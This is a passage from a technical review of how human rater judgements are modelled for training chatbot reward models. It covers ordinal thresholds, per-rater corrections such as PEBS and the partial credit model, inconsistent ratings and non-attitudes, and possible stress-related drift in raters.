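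Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs, 22% of the total, from training. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them, since their 9,125 pairs match the number before the exclusion. If two answers are equally good and three raters each flip a coin to pick one as slightly better, the averaged grade rounds to 0 in 75% of cases. The learned middle interval therefore depends on this averaging rule and doesn't measure the range of differences a rater considers negligible.

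Averaging also hides noise. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.49 for the raw grades and 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying grades, disputed pairs and zeros. A model fitted to the processed grades describes a far more consistent judge than the individual raters.

### One scale for every prompt

The same learned thresholds still apply to every rater, although some raters are stricter than others. The model also assumes the same noise for every prompt. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model, this noise is disagreement between raters. Each answer has a fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for all pairs.

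People may disagree more about poems than about arithmetic. Suppose one answer is better by 1 in both cases, but the noise scale is 2 for poems and 0.5 for arithmetic. Then 62% of people choose the better poem and 88% choose the better calculation. Fitting a reward model to these choices with a noise scale of 1 gives reward differences of 0.5 for poems and 2 for arithmetic, so the same improvement counts four times as much in arithmetic.

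Llama 2's results show that the same grade can mean different things in different kinds of comparison. The table gives the share of choices that each of Meta's two reward models predicted correctly on its own subject.

| Grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

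When judging safety, raters may have reserved "significantly better" for clearer differences, or agreed with each other more. The safety model may also have been better at its task, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The steps between grades are also uneven. In log-odds, the helpfulness figures are 0.19, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.43 from the weakest grade to the strongest, so the last step is more than twice as large as either of the others. This is partly because the top grade has no upper limit, but evenly spaced margins are still questionable.

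Afsharrad and colleagues' noise tests don't address these assumptions. One test moved grades up or down one level at random. They describe this as a model of raters who consistently misplace their thresholds, but random shifts add noise without making any rater stricter or more lenient. Replacing grades with random ones, which resembles a lapse rate, did more damage. The RewardBench score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced and 75.7% with half. They did not run the hand-set methods on the same corrupted grades, so the tests cannot show whether thresholds are less affected by noise.

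### Predicting a distribution of grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) allows the uncertainty to vary between answers. Its model, OPRM, gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A over B) = sum over all grades s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s).

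If answer A gets a 5, 6 or 7 with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and answer B gets a 5 or 6 with equal probability, A scores higher 55% of the time, B 10%, and they tie 35%. OPRM has no thresholds to fit and can give one answer a narrow distribution and another a wide one.

The paper proposes using the width of a score distribution as a measure of uncertainty, and two separate peaks as a sign that raters disagree. But training on choices alone doesn't determine these shapes. Since the data contain no ties, the loss is lower for distributions that rarely tie. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a model can fit the data perfectly by always giving B a 5 and giving A a 9 in 60% of cases and a 1 in the rest, even if everyone finds the answers almost equally good.

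OPRM was trained on 130,000 comparisons. Its 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the best earlier model in the paper's table. Training the same language model with a Bradley-Terry loss gave scores 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than OPRM's, and this gap is a better estimate of what the new loss adds. On a role-playing test, OPRM scored 68.1% overall and a Bradley-Terry model with margins scored 67.9%.

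The developers then added labels of absolute quality to steer "bad" answers towards grades 1 to 3, "normal" ones towards 4 to 6 and "good" ones towards 7 to 9, again setting the boundaries by hand. With labels that people had carefully checked, the role-playing score rose to 70.2%, but with rougher labels, written mostly by an AI model, the results on general benchmarks were mixed. The labels also halved the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The paper compares this with an untrained language model (26.7 points), so it is unclear whether OPRM is better calibrated than a trained Bradley-Terry model. The experiments evaluate reward models but do not use them to train a chatbot.

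### Checking the curve

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the logistic curve a useful approximation of human preferences. A direct check would group new comparisons by the predicted reward difference and count how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. Llama 2's table comes close, but it groups comparisons by the rater's grade, which contains the same noise as the choice. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on sets of four answers, but the benchmark determines which answer is best, so the test doesn't measure how often raters would choose it. The paper also shows results only for the ten best-calibrated models.

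HelpSteer2 offers another partial check, because its raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 before comparing the two. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the averaged preference grade. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, so the comparisons captured differences that the rating scale missed. But the same people gave both kinds of judgement in one sitting and may have tried to keep them consistent.

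Comparing three answers in pairs would test the curve without a reward model. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the logistic curve predicts that 98.8% prefer A to C, and a normal curve predicts 99.5%. Few datasets could distinguish those two figures. Lapses would be easy to detect, however, because if raters answered 15% of comparisons by coin flip, no more than 92.5% could be expected to prefer one answer to another.

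A mismatch of this kind makes the learned reward depend on which comparisons the developers collect. Suppose only 90% of people prefer A to C. Training on A against B and B against C puts A's reward 4.4 above C's, while training on A against C alone puts it only 2.2 above. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if no Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on how often each answer appears in the data. As a chatbot improves and produces different answers, new comparisons can therefore change the fitted rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed.

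## Differences between raters and drift within a rater in language-model feedback

Afsharrad and colleagues learned a single set of thresholds for all raters from graded preferences. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate thresholds for each rater. Veterinary practitioners and students judged claims from AI-written answers to clinical questions. They scored how much harm could follow if a claim was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 ("no clinical consequence") to 5 ("direct patient harm"). Agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46), partly because people used the scale differently.

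### Separate thresholds for each rater

Kartáč and colleagues used the partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982 for test questions that can earn part marks. Here the claim takes the place of the person sitting the test, and the rater takes the place of the question. If v is the latent harm of a claim and θₖ is the rater's threshold between the scores k − 1 and k, then

ln(P(k | v) / P(k − 1 | v)) = v − θₖ.

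When v equals a threshold θₖ, the scores on either side of it are equally likely. The lowest score has a weight of 1, and each higher score has the weight of the score below it multiplied by exp(v − θₖ), where θₖ is the threshold between them. The probability of each of the five scores is its weight divided by the sum of all five weights.

In the ordinal model, each threshold separates all the lower scores from all the higher ones, so the thresholds are always in increasing order. In the partial credit model, each threshold separates only two neighbouring scores, so the thresholds can be out of order, as they were for one rater. The score between two out-of-order thresholds is never the most likely one.

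Suppose rater A has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and rater B has them at −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 3. Both sets average zero, but B gives a 4 more readily than A does and a 5 less readily.

| Latent harm of the claim | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Kartáč and colleagues found differences of this general kind. With one exception, their raters were close in "harm sensitivity", but they differed substantially in their thresholds. Harm sensitivity here means how readily a person gives high scores overall, so it measures severity, not d′. The standard partial credit model assumes the same noise for every rater, so it cannot show whether some people perceive harm more sharply than others.

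As a separate check on noise, Kartáč and colleagues compared the scatter of each rater's scores around the model's predictions with the scatter expected under the model. The ratio stayed between 0.7 and 1.3 for every rater, so nobody seems to have answered at random. But a rater's lasting disagreement with the others about which claims are harmful would also count as scatter.

The study covered 4,986 claims, with three ratings each. Six practitioners and twelve students or recent graduates worked on this task and a second one. If all eighteen rated harm, each gave about 830 scores, which is plenty for estimating four thresholds. The estimates for claims were less certain, with a reliability of 0.76 compared with 0.99 for raters. With an alpha of 0.46, the formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.72 for the plain mean of three ratings. Correcting for the raters' thresholds may therefore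 have improved the scores only slightly, although the two reliabilities are calculated differently.

A study of eighteen people on one task can show that thresholds differ, but not how much they differ among raters in general. The instructions gave examples for every score, and a pilot round screened the raters, which probably made them more alike in severity than people who score chatbots by taste. Kartáč and colleagues used the corrected scores to test AI judges and did not train a reward model on them. The best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.76 with the experts, but that figure does not reflect how the judges used the scale. Most judges gave a 4 most often, whereas the experts' scores centred on 3.

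### Pulling uncertain raters towards the group

Few people who rate chatbots give 830 scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects each rater's scale with only two numbers. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line from the predicted reward r to the rater's score s:

s = αr + β + error.

A generous rater has a high offset β, and the slope α is how much a rater's score rises when the predicted reward rises by one. Unlike plain standardisation, fitting α and β for each rater accounts for the quality of the answers that rater saw, at least as the reward model scores them.

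A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so PEBS combines it with the group's line:

α_used = ω α_own + (1 − ω) α_group, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated slope. V falls as the rater gives more scores. The same formula applies to the offset, with its own τ² and V.

Raj's main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each rater gave between 6 and 144 scores. The offsets had an estimated variance of 115.7 and the errors had a standard deviation of 23.5, so V for the offset is 23.5² divided by the number of scores. The table applies these figures to two hypothetical raters. Estimated from their own scores alone, both have an offset of 80 and a slope of 16, in a group with an offset of 60 and a slope of 8.

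| | Rater with 6 scores | Rater with 144 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the rater's own offset | 56% | 97% |
| Offset used | 71 | 79 |
| Weight of the rater's own slope | about 20% | about 86% |
| Slope used | about 10 | about 15 |

PEBS attributes part of the first rater's generosity to chance and gives little weight to the unusual slope, because estimating a slope takes more scores than estimating an offset.

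Raj trained a reward model on PRISM comparisons, fitted the corrections for 1,394 raters, and predicted scores that the fit had not used.

| Correction | Root mean squared error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| PEBS | 23.3 |

Giving each person a separate line and pulling those lines towards the group reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. Most of the reduction came from the separate lines. Correcting only each person's offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and this reduction persisted even when Raj shuffled the rewards, because someone who has scored generously before will probably do so again. Only the slope, which added about one percentage point, needs a reward model that can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

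PEBS also reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, but by only 1.2% on a dataset of ratings grouped by author. P-GenRM, a method that groups similar raters, reduced the error in predicting scores by 8.1% in conversations left out of the fit, compared with 5.9% for PEBS.

With about three scores per rater, the correction predicted worse than a single line for everyone, and Raj recommends using it only when there are at least five. It made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM raters. Raters with unusual standards who gave few scores are especially at risk because PEBS moves them towards the majority, and Raj advises checking whether this affects minority groups. On MultiPref, which has five-point preferences instead of a 0–100 scale, the gain was only 0.5%, although a formula that had closely forecast the gains on other datasets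 predicted 18.0%.

PEBS cannot change which of two answers scores higher for a given rater if the slope is positive. The reward model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly with and without it. The correction could still matter when training depends on the size of the reward. Raj reports that, in one reinforcement learning test, training collapsed with the uncorrected reward as the chatbot moved away from its starting point, but not with the corrected reward.

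Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained two chatbots on the new labels. Their accuracy at predicting new users' preferences rose by 9 and 13 percentage points. But an increasing linear correction cannot reverse the order of a pair that belongs to one rater, so the improvement may come from relabelling the data with the reward model rather than from PEBS.

### A straight line or free thresholds

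An offset and a slope, like plain standardisation, cannot correct uneven thresholds such as rater B's in the veterinary example. Even the best straight line from A's average scores to B's is off by up to a quarter of a point, because B scores mildly harmful claims too high and the most harmful ones too low.

Free thresholds can describe B exactly. On a five-point scale they require four parameters per rater instead of two, which can be estimated from hundreds of scores. On a scale from 0 to 100 they would require a hundred, and no PRISM rater gave enough scores to estimate that many.

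The two studies also suggest that the problems with raters' feedback depend on the task. The veterinary raters, who had detailed instructions, were similar in overall severity, so correcting their offsets would have removed little of the difference between them. On PRISM, offsets accounted for most of the difference between raters.

One compromise, which neither study tested, would be to shrink each rater's thresholds towards the average across raters. Someone with six scores would then get nearly the average thresholds, and someone with 800 would keep their own. Assigning thresholds by demographic group would not be an adequate substitute, at least on PRISM. Raj examined six traits, including age, education and politics, and only gender was significantly related to a rater's correction. It explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets.

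### The same rater on another occasion

All these corrections assume that a person's scale stays fixed. Raj tested this by fitting the corrections to the earlier 80% of the scores and predicting the later 20%. The gain on PRISM fell only from 8.6% to 7.6%, so the raters' offsets were fairly stable over the period. It fell further, to 5.9%, when the test used whole conversations left out of the fit. Part of what looks like a personal scale may therefore be specific to one conversation, reflecting, for example, its topic or the rater's mood that day.

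Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that many answers may not reflect genuine preferences at all. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

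| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Average difference over all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points and the overall average difference is 23.7, the remaining fifth must differ by more than 58 points on average. But the exact repeats among those inconsistent pairs differed by an average of 35.

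The PluriHarms pairs compare ratings of two different prompts, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. They come from only seven pairs of prompts, rated by up to 100 people, and in four of the seven one prompt is more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points in each score would explain the 29%, but it predicts differences above 30 points in only 3.4% of cases. Lapses, a mixture of steady and unsteady raters, or a real effect of the wording could explain the excess. One person scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 and a differently worded version as 0.

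### What happened when the inconsistent raters were removed

On PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In the paper's detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's summary describes this gap as a shift in the average rating, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount.

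The verdicts changed because the consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency rather than averaging out.

The cause could also run the other way, because the scale stops at 100. Suppose two people's impressions of the same set of prompts have noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, but one person's average 70 and the other's average 100, with anything higher recorded as 100. On two equivalent prompts, the first person's scores will differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time, and the second person's only 9% of the time. A filter for inconsistency would then remove strict raters who are no noisier than the lenient ones, and the majority would become more lenient. Fitting each person's noise and thresholds together would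 help separate these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. They would therefore be of little use for identifying inconsistent raters in advance, and a project would have to measure consistency directly.

### Answers with no stable value behind them

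The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people who rate chatbot responses do the same, and call such answers non-attitudes.

Their main evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which a person scored the same chatbot's answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently. They sorted these cases into four types:

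| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Mistake or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

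A threshold model gives every answer a latent value. From the three scores for the greeting, it would infer a value of about 53 with a lot of noise, and further scores would only make that estimate more precise, even if the person has no view of greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types need different remedies. A project should discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions when people construct a preference on the spot, fix the task when it confuses people, and train with confidence only on the rest. They accept that variable answers can still be informative. Someone who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

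Defenders of noise models can reply that the lapse rate already covers non-attitudes, and that an analyst can estimate a separate rate for each kind of question, which might be high for greetings and low for medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar reply and object that the errors they found lean towards leniency, whereas ordinary noise is symmetric. But a noise model can also include asymmetric lapses, where people who answer without a view say "harmless" more often than "harmful".

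However, a lapse rate does not show why a rater's answer did not depend on the behaviour. A person with no opinion and a person who did not read the text can produce the same scores, but only the second needs a reminder to pay attention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Offering a "no opinion" button would test more directly whether raters lack an opinion.

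Their sorting also does not establish that the raters lacked opinions. The coder relied heavily on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, and classified all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. PRISM raters also scored answers from several chatbots, so the same greeting may have looked better beside a poor answer than beside a good one. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they cannot show how often people repeat their scores.

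Repeating questions also doesn't reveal when raters interpret a criterion differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each may still answer consistently. A threshold model that assumes a shared latent value would treat their disagreement as noise or as a difference in strictness, although they are judging different qualities.

### Stress as a source of shared drift

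A rater's mood or fatigue could change their answers for hours or weeks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that raters who work under prolonged stress come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and postpone advice, and they propose an audit for this bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

If a fraction f of the comparisons comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. Nobody has measured f or δ in practice, but if f were 20% and δ were 15 percentage points, an even choice would become 53% to 47%. Collecting more answers under the same conditions would not reduce this shift. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the shift would add 0.12 to the comforting reply's reward advantage. If later training maximises reward minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the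 added reward would, at the optimum, multiply the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

If stress only made a rater stricter, it would not cause this bias in comparisons, because the added strictness would affect both responses equally and cancel out. To cause the bias, stress has to change how much the rater values comfort relative to other qualities. With ratings, a change in strictness alone would alter the data.

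Shared working conditions make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for comforting replies will grow with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires data that companies keep private. It is the only one of their five predictions that directly concerns raters; the other four concern the chatbots. For example, they expect comforting language to be most pronounced when users mention grief, abuse or loneliness, and they expect chatbots trained by different groups of raters to differ most on those topics.

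Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the open chatbot Tulu 3 and collect five replies to each. Programs would count comforting phrases, measure how early comfort appears, and compare the number of comforting sentences with the number that offer advice or resources. The pilot has no results yet, and the researchers state that it would only test their measurements. It could not detect stress in human raters, especially since GPT-4o, an AI model, judged the new comparisons used to train the second version. Existing evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

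Preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater. They usually lack direct measures of the rater's mood or stress, and records of what the rater saw earlier, hours worked, breaks and workload. They often also omit whether the rater switched between moderating harmful content and comparing answers. An auditor can then use only substitutes, such as the recent share of distressing prompts or the gaps between answers. If a shift in ratings coincides with new instructions or a new chatbot version, that change would be a simpler explanation than stress.

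PRISM includes rater identities and timestamps, so it could be used to test whether scores drift on average as people continue. Tracing one person's threshold is harder, because the method of Vloeberghs and colleagues recovered a simulated threshold's path from about 500 answers per person, and no PRISM rater gave more than 144. HelpSteer2 does not release rater identities, so it cannot be used to test even for average drift. Future projects could repeat a few identical chatbot answers at the start, middle and end of each rater's sessions, and record workload alongside the scores. Changes in the scores for these repeated answers could then be compared with the rater's working conditions, since the answers themselves would not have changed.
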